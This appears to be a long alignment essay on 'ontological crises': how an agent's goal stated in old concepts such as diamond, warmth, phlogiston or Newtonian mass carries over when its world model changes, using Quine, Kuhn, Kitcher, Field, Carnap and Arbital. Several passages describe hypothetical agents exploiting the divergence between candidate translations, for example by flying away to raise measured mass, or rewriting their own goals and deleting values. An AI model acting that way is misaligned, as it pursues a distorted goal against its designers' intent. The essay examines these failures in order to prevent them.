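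A further test used Pythia, a family of small language models. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then has Kristi give something to someone, and the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible mappings perfectly matched this algorithm to untrained models with random weights.

This would be disastrous for a goal. With a flexible enough φ, a programmer could "find" the concept of diamond in a network of random numbers. $U \circ \varphi$ would then be a well-formed goal, but the network would contain no information about diamonds because all of it would be in φ.

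The theorem does not mean that such mappings are easy to find or work on new cases. One mapping that Sutter and colleagues tested did badly on sentences with names that were not in its training data. In a simpler task, one of their algorithms scored around 50 per cent with every type of mapping they tried, apparently because even the most flexible type was not flexible enough.

### Limits on complexity

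The obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings. The proof of triviality no longer applies if researchers allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the network's internal space but not bend it. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear mapping approached a perfect score only after full training, and its score roughly followed the model's ability. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

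But networks seem to store some information nonlinearly, so allowing only linear mappings could miss concepts that are present. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance simplicity against accuracy. They say their results incline them towards linear mappings, but admit they can't justify this preference formally.

Preferring some mappings to others is at least partly justified, and not just a matter of taste, because the reasons concern what a good score is evidence of. A successful mapping is evidence that a network has a concept only if the mapping would have failed on a network without it. The eight-layer mapping doesn't meet this standard, because it also succeeds on random networks. Linear mappings do much better, though they sometimes score higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task. Testing on new names is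 a similar safeguard.

Neither test rules out a proxy function, which works as well for new cases as for old ones. The shifted manual is more complicated than ours only when written in our vocabulary. For speakers whose basic words already followed the shifted manual, ours would be the more complicated one. Rejecting proxy functions as too complicated therefore only expresses a preference for our own words, unless something outside language makes some vocabularies better than others.

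### Natural properties

In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis argued that if several interpretations fit everything people say and do, the correct one is the one that assigns more natural things and properties to their words. He thought a property is more natural when the things that share it really resemble each other. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property, but being either a rabbit or a Tuesday is not. Lewis ranked other properties roughly by how long their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones, with shorter definitions counting as more natural.

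A follower of Quine can try to shift the meaning of the word "natural" as well, so that the shifted manual counts as the natural one. Hilary Putnam made moves of this kind. Reynolds points out that such a move can at best defend the shifted manual, and can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept it. Lewis answered that his constraint requires the properties to be natural, whatever anybody calls them, and is not just another sentence to be interpreted.

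If Lewis is right about the world, naturalness gives a reason to prefer one translation that doesn't depend on labels. It is less useful to an agent in an ontological crisis, because the agent has just changed its mind about what the world is made of. Its ranking of natural properties has therefore changed too, and may change again. The ranking can also contain ties. Carbon and carbon-12 are both legitimate kinds in nuclear physics, so naturalness doesn't obviously settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond.

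It is also unclear why a goal should follow natural boundaries. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Each is a more natural kind than the two together, but that does not show that a collector who wanted jade wanted only one of them. Lewis's rule is most convincing for goals that were always about some underlying property, as a chemist's might be, and much less convincing for goals about appearance or custom.

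### Causal contact

Another reply is that "London" refers to London because people were dealing with London, not Everest, when they learned and used the name. Reynolds mentions this objection without pursuing it, but it is the most direct answer to the shifted manual. An artificial agent might have the relevant history in logs of which sensor readings changed which variable.

Causal contact helps less with the rabbit. Everyone who has dealt with a rabbit has also dealt with its parts and with a stage of its life, so the causal history of "gavagai" favours none of these as the word's meaning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a related difficulty, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Dogs may regularly cause a certain state in a brain or a network, but so do the light they reflect and the occasional horse on a dark evening. Causes alone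 don't settle whether the state represents dogs, patterns of light, or both dogs and badly lit horses.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for. On the theories they discuss, a state represents dogs if it has the function of helping the system respond to dogs, and a system can acquire such functions through learning. This explains why it is a mistake when a horse triggers the state. It also offers a reason for choosing φ, because a goal should follow the old concept's function.

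But training may not determine the function either. If an AI only ever met diamonds together with their images on its webcam, then a state that helped it find diamonds also helped it find images of diamonds, so its past successes fit both functions. Programmers could separate the two by training it on cases where a diamond or its image appears without the other, such as a photograph held up to the camera, but they would have to think of those cases beforehand.

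### Where the indeterminacy lies

In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) claim that indeterminacy of translation is concentrated in a recognizable class of concepts rather than present everywhere. Their examples include honorifics and words whose meaning has drifted over centuries.

One approach represents a concept by the cloud of points that a language model produces for a word, one for each sentence containing the word. A good mapping between the clouds of two words must send the centre of one cloud to within a distance ε of the centre of the other. It must also keep neighbouring uses near each other, with an average error in their ranking below δ. If no mapping does both, the pair is unalignable.

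This can happen in three ways. The target language may lack a distinction that the source language makes, as English lacks many honorifics. A word's meaning may have changed so much that no single translation suits all periods, as with the Chinese *qíng*, which once meant mainly the facts of a situation and now means feeling. Or the two words may belong to different categories.

This list of warning signs is useful to anyone translating a goal, but it doesn't solve Quine's problem. A proxy function can shift the reference of "rabbit" as easily as that of an honorific. On this definition, a concept is unalignable when no mapping is good enough, whereas Quine's problem was that too many mappings are. Hsieh and Lian describe something closer to Kuhn's local failures of translation.

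The definition also depends on which language model produces the clouds and on the values of ε and δ. A pair of words that fails with strict tolerances may pass with looser ones. The geometry doesn't determine how strict to be, so that choice has to depend on the translation's purpose. The evidence so far is also indirect. In a small test of one AI model on 204 languages, with ten sentences for each, a language's family predicted translation quality about as well as the amount of available data did. This fits the theory, but Hsieh and Lian accept that it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that more data would fix the failures.

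## The view that most of a goal carries over

Kuhn came to accept something close to the weak incommensurability thesis, on which only a small cluster of terms cannot be translated exactly. If he was right, an agent that changed its ontology could keep most of its goals unchanged and would have trouble only with those that involve these terms. The history of chemistry and physics gives this view a fair amount of support, although an AI may lack some of the advantages human scientists had.

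### From paradigms to groups of words

Kuhn first made a much larger claim. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called paradigms "incommensurable", and by a paradigm he often meant everything that scientists in a tradition share, including their concepts, instruments, methods and standards. He argued that scientists with different paradigms disagree about which problems matter, use old words for new concepts and in some sense "practice their trades in different worlds". In his account, the move to Einstein's physics required the "whole conceptual web" of space, time, matter and force to change at once. If that were right, an agent could hardly keep a goal about mass while replacing all the concepts connected to it.

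Sankey traces how Kuhn narrowed his claim of incommensurability. By 1970 Kuhn held that a revolution changes only some of the groups into which scientists sort things. For example, chemists classed alloys as compounds before John Dalton's atomic theory and as mixtures after it. Most substances stayed in the same group, so chemists kept using the old names for the groups. In 1983 Kuhn called this narrower claim local incommensurability.

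Kuhn's example was phlogiston chemistry. A modern chemist can translate word for word most of an eighteenth-century report about heating and weighing things. The difficult terms are "phlogiston" and its derivatives, along with "principle" and "element". A principle was a substance that gave its characteristic property to whatever contained it, and phlogiston was the principle that made things burn. Kuhn accepted that we can often say in modern words what a phlogiston chemist was talking about on a particular occasion. But explaining "phlogiston" requires the word "principle", and explaining "principle" requires "element" in its old sense. Students have to learn the three terms together, and modern chemistry has no matching set.

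Sankey points out that a change of meaning need not prevent translation, although Kuhn sometimes wrote as if any change did. Two words might simply swap meanings, and a phrase can replace a missing word. Translation fails only if the old term cannot be defined in the new language. This helps an agent translating its goal, since a better model of the world will usually have the terms to define more things than the old one did.

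Even if most terms translate, a goal can consist entirely of the few that don't. An agent that wants only phlogiston gains little from being able to translate "flask". Also, as Sankey notes in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, the translation failures Kuhn described occur within a natural language that both sides still speak. Chemists who gave up phlogiston still had the words for flames, metals and everyday objects. An agent that adds a new theory of physics to its model is in a similar position, but one that learns a new model from scratch may not have a large vocabulary in common with its old model.

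### Categories that cut across each other

In his later work, Kuhn explained why the difficult words resist translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed a no-overlap principle, under which two of a theory's kinds may share members only if one contains the other. A theory can have both "dog" and "mammal" because all dogs are mammals, but a theory that has "dog" and "cat" can't also have a kind that includes half of the dogs and half of the cats.

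Ptolemy's planets were the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus removed the sun and the moon from the list and added the earth. The two kinds share five members and neither contains the other, so a Copernican can't add Ptolemy's "planet" to the Copernican scheme. Kuhn thought that adding it would create conflicting expectations, because people who use a kind term expect its members to obey certain laws. Mars would be a planet in both senses, so they would expect it to circle the earth under one and the sun under the other.

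Now suppose an agent has the goal of photographing Ptolemy's planets and then adopts Copernicus's theory. If its new model keeps track of individual bodies, the mapping φ is easy to write down, because the agent can simply list the seven bodies. If the model records only what kind of thing each body is, the agent has to use probabilities. Five of the six Copernican planets are also Ptolemaic ones, so

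$$\varphi(\text{planet}_{\text{Ptolemy}} \mid \text{planet}_{\text{Copernicus}}) = \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

The agent would then value a photograph of the earth as much as one of Mars, and would place almost no value on one of the sun, which its model records only as one star among thousands.

When the categories of two theories cut across each other, Kuhn's principle keeps the old word out of the new theory's list of kinds, so the old kind can't be translated into a new one. A goal that uses the word can still be translated, as long as the new model contains enough detail to pick out the things the word applied to.

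A list of seven bodies doesn't settle new cases, however. It leaves out Uranus, which astronomers discovered in 1781. The agent could instead use a rule that Ptolemy would have recognized, and count anything in the sky that wanders against the fixed stars as a planet. That rule includes Uranus, but it also includes artificial satellites.

### Learning a language instead of translating it

In his 1970 postscript to *Structure*, Kuhn advised scientists who couldn't understand each other to become translators. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, describes how Kuhn later withdrew this advice, after he came to see studying an old theory as learning a second language. He said that "untranslatable" was a better word than "incommensurable".

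Kuhn got the idea as a graduate student, when he found passages of Aristotle's physics that seemed like nonsense. They made sense once he stopped reading "motion" as only change of place. Aristotle's word also covered growth, decay and changes of quality.

Suppose an agent with Aristotle's concepts has the goal of preventing all motion in a storeroom. If it translates "motion" with the modern word, it will bolt down the shelves and let the fruit rot. An agent that had learned Aristotle's language could instead restate the goal as a long phrase about changes of place, size, and quality, and about things coming into and going out of existence. This would probably be good enough for the storeroom. Kuhn insisted that some of Aristotle's claims, such as the impossibility of a void, can't be put into Newtonian words however many we use, but it is hard to think of an ordinary goal that depends on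 those claims.

Unlike someone relying on a dictionary, a fluent speaker can also apply a word to new cases without having a definition of it. An agent that kept its old model could likewise present it with a new situation and check whether the old concept applies. This works well for a new kind of fruit, but badly for a situation that the old concept's users had no way to imagine, because their habits don't extend to it.

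### Different meanings, same things

The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave a different reason for optimism in 1967. He relied on Gottlob Frege's distinction between the sense of a word, which is roughly the way it presents something, and its reference, which is the thing itself. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. Scheffler argued that theories need to share only reference to agree or disagree. Ptolemy and Copernicus can disagree about whether Mars circles the earth because they are both talking about Mars.

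Kuhn and Feyerabend replied that reference also changes in the important cases, as it did for "planet". Their reply is strongest if a word refers to whatever fits the description its users give. A new theory changes many of those descriptions, so it would often change what the words refer to.

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that descriptions matter much less than this. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, points out that people can talk about weasels even if they can't tell a weasel from a stoat, and that someone who thinks tigers are spotted, plant-eating dogs still has beliefs about tigers, though false ones. On the causal theory of reference, such speakers refer to tigers because they got the word from other people, in a chain that leads back to someone who applied it to actual tigers. A new theory of tigers doesn't break that chain, so an agent could change nearly all its beliefs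 about tigers and still know which animals its goal concerned.

Raatikainen lists several philosophers who welcomed this answer to incommensurability, but adds that many philosophers of science have criticized the causal theory. One complaint is that it makes reference too easy. Suppose a chemist points to a fire and gives the name "phlogiston" to whatever substance is responsible. Oxygen plays a large part in fires, so "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen. Sankey rejects this result because nothing about oxygen resembles what chemists believed about phlogiston. They thought a burning body gives off phlogiston, whereas it takes up oxygen.

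An agent that translated "phlogiston" as "oxygen" would get its goals backwards. If it were told to fill a room with phlogiston-free air, which chemists considered the best air to breathe, it would remove the oxygen and suffocate everyone inside.

Most replies combine the two theories. Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that a pure description theory can't explain how scientists keep referring to the same thing when theories change, and that a pure causal theory can't explain how they ever fail to refer. Sankey's version requires people who name something unobservable to describe how it produces its effects. Under this version, "phlogiston" is meant to name a substance that produces fire by leaving the burning body, and because no such substance exists, the word refers to nothing.

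Even when reference survives, a goal may need more. Kuhn argued similarly, in reply to Kitcher, that a good translation has to preserve more than reference. If I ask for a photograph of the evening star over the harbour, I don't want a photograph of Venus at dawn. Steam has the same molecules as water, but someone who asks for a glass of water doesn't want steam. Kuukkanen describes Kuhn's own alternative to the causal theory, in which people learn a kind term from examples of similar and dissimilar things, and no hidden essence determines what it refers to. That account fits the request for a glass of water better, though the causal theory works better for a chemist who wants pure H₂O in any form.

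### Dephlogisticated air

In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected the gas we now call oxygen. Candles burned brightly in it, and mice survived unusually long. He believed that air supports burning by absorbing phlogiston, so he concluded that this gas was air with the phlogiston removed and called it dephlogisticated air.

Priestley seems to have been talking about something real when he described breathing "dephlogisticated air". But it seems wrong to say that air without phlogiston is oxygen, since nitrogen contains no phlogiston either. Kitcher's solution, first published in 1978, was that different uses of the same expression can refer to different things. When Priestley meant the gas he had collected, he referred to oxygen. When he meant whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air, he referred to nothing, because "phlogiston" itself never referred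 to anything.

Kitcher uses "reference potential" for all the ways a community fixes a term's reference. Speakers usually try to follow three maxims: refer to what others refer to, refer to natural kinds, and refer to what you can specify. These maxims normally pick out the same referent. They didn't for Priestley, because the natural kind in his jar was oxygen but the specification he would have given matched nothing that exists. To decide which maxim a speaker was following, Kitcher looks for the account of their beliefs and intentions that best explains why they said what they did.

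The same method works for many goals. If Priestley had asked an assistant to fill a jar with dephlogisticated air, the best explanation of his request would be that he wanted more of the gas he had been using. Although chemists have since abandoned the theory behind the request, a modern assistant could fulfil it by filling the jar with oxygen, and Priestley could check with a candle that it was the right gas.

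Historical practice supports this reading. *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements* describes chemists who used "dephlogisticated air" and other names for oxygen interchangeably, even when writing to colleagues who held a rival theory. The whole name had an equivalent in that theory, even though the word "dephlogisticated" did not. Chemists used such names partly so that others could obtain the same gas, which didn't require agreeing about what the gas was.

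The goal of collecting phlogiston doesn't survive, because phlogiston doesn't exist, and an agent that took the goal literally would have no reason to do anything. But related goals may survive. Metalworkers heated ore with charcoal, and phlogiston chemists believed that the ore turned into metal by absorbing phlogiston from the charcoal. An agent told to add phlogiston to the ore until it became metal could heat it with charcoal, as the metalworkers did. Even the goal of collecting phlogiston might survive if it came from Richard Kirwan, who identified phlogiston with the gas we call hydrogen.

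Kitcher's account is less helpful when a single statement depends on both ways of fixing a term's reference. Suppose Priestley had said that dephlogisticated air contains no phlogiston and is pleasant to breathe. The first half seems to be about the theoretical substance and the second about the gas in the jar, yet he presumably meant the same thing by "dephlogisticated air" in both. If a goal had this form, the agent could not look up which of the two was intended and would have to ask what the goal was for.

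### Two kinds of mass

Phlogiston has no successor in modern chemistry, whereas Newton's concept of mass has two. In relativity, physicists can speak of an object's rest mass, m₀, which is its mass when it isn't moving. They can also speak of its relativistic mass, which increases with its speed v:

$$m_{\text{rel}} = \gamma m_0, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where c is the speed of light.

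In Newton's physics, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same at any speed. In relativity no quantity has both properties. Relativistic mass has the first and rest mass has the second, so mass is in much the same position as impetus. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word "mass" referred to. In Field's terms, the word partially refers to both. A Newtonian statement about mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither.

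Physicists still disagree about which quantity to call mass. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that the use of relativistic mass had declined, partly because of standard practice in particle physics. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends it on the ground that mass measures an object's resistance to acceleration, which grows with speed. Much of the debate Brown describes is about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners. Logic and clarity are good reasons to choose a definition for a textbook, but they are not evidence about what a Newtonian agent's goal was.

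Theoretical terms like "mass", whose definition two quantities fit about equally well, may be uncommon. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that nobody can say precisely which assumptions define a theoretical term, but that this normally makes no difference to what the term refers to, because usually one thing fits every reasonable version of the definition.

Suppose an agent that uses Newtonian physics has the goal of increasing a particular object's mass, and then learns relativity. It could translate the goal as increasing either the object's rest mass or its relativistic mass, which is the rest mass multiplied by the Lorentz factor γ.

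| Speed of the object | Relativistic mass divided by rest mass |
|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 1.0000000000005 |
| 30 kilometres per second (the earth in its orbit) | 1.000000005 |
| One tenth of the speed of light | 1.005 |
| Nine tenths of the speed of light | 2.29 |
| 99 per cent of the speed of light | 7.09 |

At 300 metres per second, which is faster than most airliners fly, an object's relativistic mass exceeds its rest mass by about 5 parts in 10¹³, or half a billionth of a gram for a one-kilogram object. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 2.29 times the rest mass.

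If the agent bolts more metal to the object, both its rest mass and its relativistic mass increase. If the agent speeds the object up, only the relativistic mass increases, so this serves the goal under one translation and achieves nothing under the other. Relativistic mass also depends on how fast the observer is moving relative to the object. An agent that measured it in its own reference frame could increase it without touching the object, by flying away very fast. This is a decent reason to prefer rest mass, since the goal was to change the object.

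Rest mass also differs from Newtonian mass. In relativity, an object has slightly more rest mass when it is hot than when it is cold, because the energy inside it contributes to its mass. Heating a sealed flask that holds a kilogram of water from 20 to 100 degrees adds almost four billionths of a gram, whereas in Newtonian physics it would add nothing. Both translations therefore give the agent a new way to pursue its goal, and neither is exactly the old goal.

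### Are the recovered laws Newton's?

Physicists usually say that Newton's mechanics is a limiting case of relativity. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit*, quotes Lev Landau's textbook, which obtains the classical formulas by letting the speed of light go to infinity. In that limit γ becomes 1 and the two masses become equal. At low speeds,

$$\gamma \approx 1 + \frac{v^2}{2c^2},$$

so the relativistic formulas are the Newtonian ones with a tiny correction.

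Kuhn denied that this derivation recovers Newton's laws. The equations look the same, but their symbols still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. Mass is conserved in Newton's theory, but in Einstein's it can turn into energy. At low speeds people can measure the two kinds of mass in the same way, but Kuhn wrote that "even then they must not be conceived to be the same". To get Newton's laws, we would have to change the definitions of the symbols as well.

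This may well be right about the laws, but it matters much less for goals. A goal gives scores to states of the world, so a conceptual difference affects it only by changing some state's score. If the agent has to choose the heavier of two parcels, it will choose the same one whichever concept of mass it uses, unless their masses are almost exactly equal. The difference between conserved and convertible mass can affect the choice only if the agent can do something like heat the flask, and even that changes the mass by only billionths of a gram. As with the strict second law of thermodynamics, the exceptions are goals about the old concept's exact properties, such as finding a quantity that collisions never change and that is the same for every observer.

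Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, goes further and argues that the two theories can refer to the same thing. If a bag of five-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Small errors don't matter when the possible answers are far apart, which Norton calls "sparse". When they are "dense", like the fractions between 10 and 11, the slightest error leads to a different answer. Norton thinks that physical quantities are sparse. Newton's theory was slightly wrong about the mass of the moon, but there was nothing else nearby for the word "mass" to refer to.

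Mass is an awkward example for this argument because relativity has two very similar versions of it. For the moon, rest mass and relativistic mass are extremely close, and both agree with Newton at low speeds. Norton's argument shows that the Newtonian was referring to something in that small range, but not which of the two. That is enough for an agent that stays at low speeds. Temperature suits the argument better. Norton defines it as whatever determines whether two bodies will remain unchanged when they come into contact, and says that no other quantity could do this equally well.

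Norton expects no resolution of the general debate, because scientific realists tend to think that possible referents are sparse and their opponents tend to think that they are dense. An agent can proceed without settling that debate, by searching its new model for quantities that match the old concept under ordinary conditions and counting them. The translation is fairly safe if there is only one, and if there are two, the agent can calculate where they differ.

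### When an agent seeks out the extremes

Suppose two candidate goals, $U_1$ and $U_2$, never differ by more than a small amount ε under ordinary conditions. An agent that chooses the best ordinary state according to $U_1$ can't do very badly according to $U_2$. Call its choice $s_1$, and let $s_2$ be the ordinary state that is best according to $U_2$. Then

$$U_2(s_1) \ge U_1(s_1) - \varepsilon \ge U_1(s_2) - \varepsilon \ge U_2(s_2) - 2\varepsilon.$$

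The agent can lose at most 2ε by using the wrong candidate. For a one-kilogram object that never goes faster than 300 metres per second, this is about a billionth of a gram.

A capable agent may not stay within ordinary conditions. Suppose there are a million possible states. In all but ten of them, the two candidates agree and give scores between 0 and 10. In the remaining ten, $U_1$ gives 100 and $U_2$ gives 0. An agent that maximizes $U_1$ will always choose one of those ten, even though the candidates agree about 99.999 per cent of states and nearly all of the goal seems to have carried over.

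The view that most of a goal carries over faces a serious objection. Kuhn's shared vocabulary and the low-speed limit both concern how many cases the old and new concepts agree about. But for an optimizer, an agent that searches for the highest-scoring option, what matters is whether they agree about the cases it brings about. Those cases are often unusual, because someone would probably have already noticed an ordinary state with a very high score. A more powerful agent can also reach more extreme conditions, so it is more likely to reach some where the candidate translations disagree.

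Some goals, such as a thermostat's, don't push an agent in that direction. The energy required also matters. Accelerating one kilogram to nine tenths of the speed of light takes at least 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, about as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases, and increases the relativistic mass by 1.29 kilograms. Adding a bag of sand would increase the mass by the same amount. The danger is greatest when the agent has to make some quantity as large as possible, since it will use the sand and then look for other ways to increase the quantity.

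The usual reply is to limit what the agent may do, for example by keeping it within the conditions in which the old model was accurate, where the 2ε guarantee holds. For mass, programmers could simply set a speed limit, because relativity implies how much the two candidates differ at any speed.

Another approach is to let the agent go anywhere but count a change as an improvement only to the extent that every candidate does. If $s_0$ is the present state, the agent would maximize

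$$V(s) = \min\big(U_1(s) - U_1(s_0),\ U_2(s) - U_2(s_0)\big).$$

Adding a kilogram of sand to a stationary object scores 1 because it raises both the object's rest mass and its relativistic mass by a kilogram. Speeding the object up scores 0 because it leaves the rest mass unchanged. The rule works here because both candidates are measured in kilograms. Candidates without a shared unit would first need a common scale.

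The second approach depends on having a complete list of candidates, and Field's list of two may be incomplete. If mass is resistance to acceleration, as Petkov holds, mass also depends on the direction of the push. An object moving at nine tenths of the speed of light resists a sideways push 2.29 times as strongly as it would at rest, and a push along its direction of motion about 12 times as strongly. If programmers listed those two quantities but left out rest mass, speeding the object up would satisfy the rule.

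Staying within ordinary conditions gives some protection against this kind of mistake, because any acceptable candidate, including ones nobody has thought of, has to agree with the old goal there. But the agent then can't use much of what its new model makes possible. It also needs to know when it is leaving ordinary conditions. For mass, it only has to check speed. Nobody has a similar measure of how far a new situation is from the ones in which we learned to use words like "healthy" or "free", so an agent with goals about people would need some other way to detect that a concept had split.

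## The view that translation is a choice that can be made for reasons

An agent that knows one of its concepts has split still has to decide which part to care about. If several translations fit the facts, the agent or its designers can choose among them according to what they value. This choice adds something to the old goal, but some choices may be much better justified than others.

### Rescuing the utility function

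Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article from a website about mathematics and AI alignment, proposes that, by default, learning what things are made of shouldn't change what we care about. Astronomers similarly expect a new theory of the sky to predict the same sunrises as the old one. The rule is advice about how to value things, and people don't always follow it.

The article describes an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world to be warm, and merely feeling warm wouldn't satisfy them. Their scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles bumping into each other gives nobody a warm feeling, so some of them conclude that the warmth they loved was an illusion. Others conclude that the bathwater has as much warmth as ever, and that they now know what warmth consists of.

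According to Arbital, the disappointed group has confused a fact with a value. Heat isn't one of the universe's basic ingredients, and that is a fact. But to conclude that a warm summer is no better than a cold winter, the group also needs the premise that only basic ingredients can be valuable, which physics doesn't establish. The other group also relies on a premise about value, namely that if X turns out to be made of Y, then Y takes over X's role in the utility function unless there is a particular reason against it.

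The temperature agent that took its goal literally, and so scored every state zero, is in the same position as the disappointed group. Feyerabend may be right that the strict concept of temperature applies to nothing, but it doesn't follow that the agent should have no goal.

The default rule only helps once someone has found Y, however. For phlogiston there is no Y, and for Newton's mass there are two.

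Arbital also suggests testing a translation by imagining that you had grown up knowing the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. A good translation is one you would then take for granted. For example, a child who learned about particles and hot baths at the same time would presumably like warmth as much as any other child.

The test is less useful in a harder case, where the species had counted both fireplaces and chili peppers as warm. This is understandable, because the chemical that makes chili peppers burn activates a nerve receptor that also responds to high temperatures. But a chili pepper, unlike a fireplace, needn't be full of fast-moving particles. By default, the species keeps valuing both kinds of warmth. The discovery might instead give it a reason to change its mind about chili peppers, and then it is no longer obvious what it should value in place of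 warmth.

A child who had always known the difference between the heat of a pepper and the heat of a fire might have learned two separate words and never thought of peppers as warm. Another child, whose family valued spicy meals and log fires in the same way, might care about both. Both children know the same facts, and the test gives no basis for choosing which childhood to imagine. The test shows more convincingly that the discovery of particles alone is no reason to stop caring about warmth.

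### Keeping the value or dropping it

Arbital compares three agents. A confused agent is attached to warmth but can't reconcile this with what it knows about physics. Another has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. A third values the motion of particles just as it used to value warmth. The last two are free of internal conflict, and neither wants to become the other.

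The confused agent therefore can't use coherence to decide whether to keep the value or drop it, as the article admits. The article instead argues for keeping the value by appealing to intuitions that the confused agent still has, such as the feeling that it would be silly to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This argument wouldn't persuade an agent that had already dropped the value, nor would that agent's arguments for dropping it persuade one that had kept it.

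People have some protection against choosing a bad translation because they can't edit their emotions. Someone whom a philosopher has persuaded to stop valuing warmth will still enjoy a hot bath, and so may come to value warmth again. An AI that could rewrite its own goal would lack this protection, because once it had deleted a value, it would have no motive to restore it.

Sometimes another option is to go back to an earlier version of the goal. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric was what made warm things good. When scientists found that there was no such fluid, the species would do better to return to its earlier liking for warmth and translate that than to look for the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital considers a similar option for someone who defined goodness as whatever God commands and then lost their faith.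 They could go back to their sense of right and wrong instead of looking for the closest thing to God.

An AI may have no earlier motive to consult when it translates its goal. If its programmers wrote the goal in terms of caloric because they liked warmth, the AI never had that liking itself. It would have to ask them why they wanted caloric, or work it out from other evidence.

It is also unclear how far back to go. Many people's opposition to slavery grew partly out of the belief that God had created all souls equal. Someone who thinks this belief false would still not want to discard every value that grew out of it. One suggestion in the article is to work out where each policy would lead and show one person the results, to see whether they recoil in horror. But the article adds that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people cared so little about a glorious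 death in battle.

### Ten positions become a hundred

A choice can arise even if no concept disappears or splits, because an old state may turn out to have more detail. Suppose an agent lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to be as far to the right as possible, with utility $U(x) = x$. It then gets better sensors and finds a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The mapping φ is obvious, since new positions 0 to 9 make up old position 0, new positions 10 to 19 make up old position 1, and so on.

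The translated goal $U \circ \varphi$ gives position y a score of ⌊y/10⌋, which is y/10 rounded down. The scores form a staircase with ten flat steps, so an agent with this goal is indifferent among positions 90 to 99, which all score 9. But if the agent used to want to reach the right-hand end of the line, stopping at 90 seems odd.

We could ask for something less strict, that the new scores within each block of ten should average out to the old score:

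$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{y\,:\,\varphi(y)=x} U'(y) = U(x).$$

The staircase meets this requirement, and so does the slope

$$U'(y) = \frac{y}{10} - 0.45.$$

In the last block, the slope's scores rise from 8.55 at position 90 to 9.45 at position 99, with an average of 9. This agent wants to be at 99. If we reversed the order of the scores within every block, the averages would stay the same and the agent would want to be at 90.

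No mapping φ, even a probabilistic one, can produce the slope. $U \circ \varphi$ is always an average of old scores, so it can't exceed 9, whereas the slope reaches 9.45. If the slope is the best translation, searching for the right φ won't find it.

One way to choose among such goals is to give the agent meta-preferences, which are preferences about what utility function to have. The agent starts with all possible utility functions ranked by prior probability and adopts the highest-ranked one that meets the averaging requirement.

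The ranking could favour smoothness, meaning that states the agent can easily move between get similar scores. Renumbering the states doesn't affect smoothness, which depends on what the agent's actions do. Smoothness counts against the staircase, whose score jumps by a whole point between positions 89 and 90, while the slope's score never changes by more than 0.1 between neighbouring positions.

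Symmetry is another possible meta-preference. Suppose an agent gets one point for each marble in a bowl and then learns that marbles come in two mirror-image forms that respond identically to everything it can do. The averaging requirement would allow two points for one form and none for the other. An agent that favours symmetry would keep counting each marble as one point.

The ranking could also favour simple goals, meaning ones that a short and fast program can compute. This can conflict with smoothness. If the program stores positions as decimal numbers, it can compute the staircase by deleting the last digit, which is arguably simpler than the slope. Someone then has to decide how much each consideration matters.

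Even smoothness can be defined in more than one way. We could penalize large steps by adding up the squared changes in score between neighbouring positions, or penalize bends by adding up the squared changes in size from one step to the next. Minimizing the penalty on bends gives exactly the slope above, because a straight line has no bends. Minimizing the penalty on steps gives a curve that flattens near both ends of the line of positions, so the final move from 98 to 99 is worth only about 0.013.

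Suppose the agent starts at position 50 and every move costs it 0.06.

| Goal | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Staircase | 90 |
| Curve with the smallest steps | 95 |
| Slope with no bends | 99 |

Someone who still saw the world as ten positions would notice no difference, since all three agents end up in old position 9.

The designers of an artificial agent have to supply its meta-preferences along with its goal. For example, they might make a robot cautious about some resource, so that it prefers a guaranteed gain to an even chance of twice as much. If the robot later discovers a second resource, nothing in its goal determines how cautious to be with that one. There may be no right answer in advance, but designers who never considered such cases could be surprised by the result. Similarly, evolution gave people a liking for sugar, a fear of spiders, and brains that can come to believe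 in quantum mechanics, but no instructions for turning the likes and fears into preferences about quantum states.

### Changing the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that people who improve their concepts face similar choices. He called replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one "explication". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, lists Carnap's four requirements for the new concept. It should be usable in most cases where people used the old one, and it should have precise rules. It should also be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps people state general laws, and simple.

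Carnap's example is replacing "warmer", as judged by touch, with "higher in temperature". Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. Thermometers make the new concept precise, and it appears in simple laws about gases.

Carnap allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he thought no replacement is the correct one, although some suit a given purpose better than others. For example, biologists stopped classifying whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful to them.

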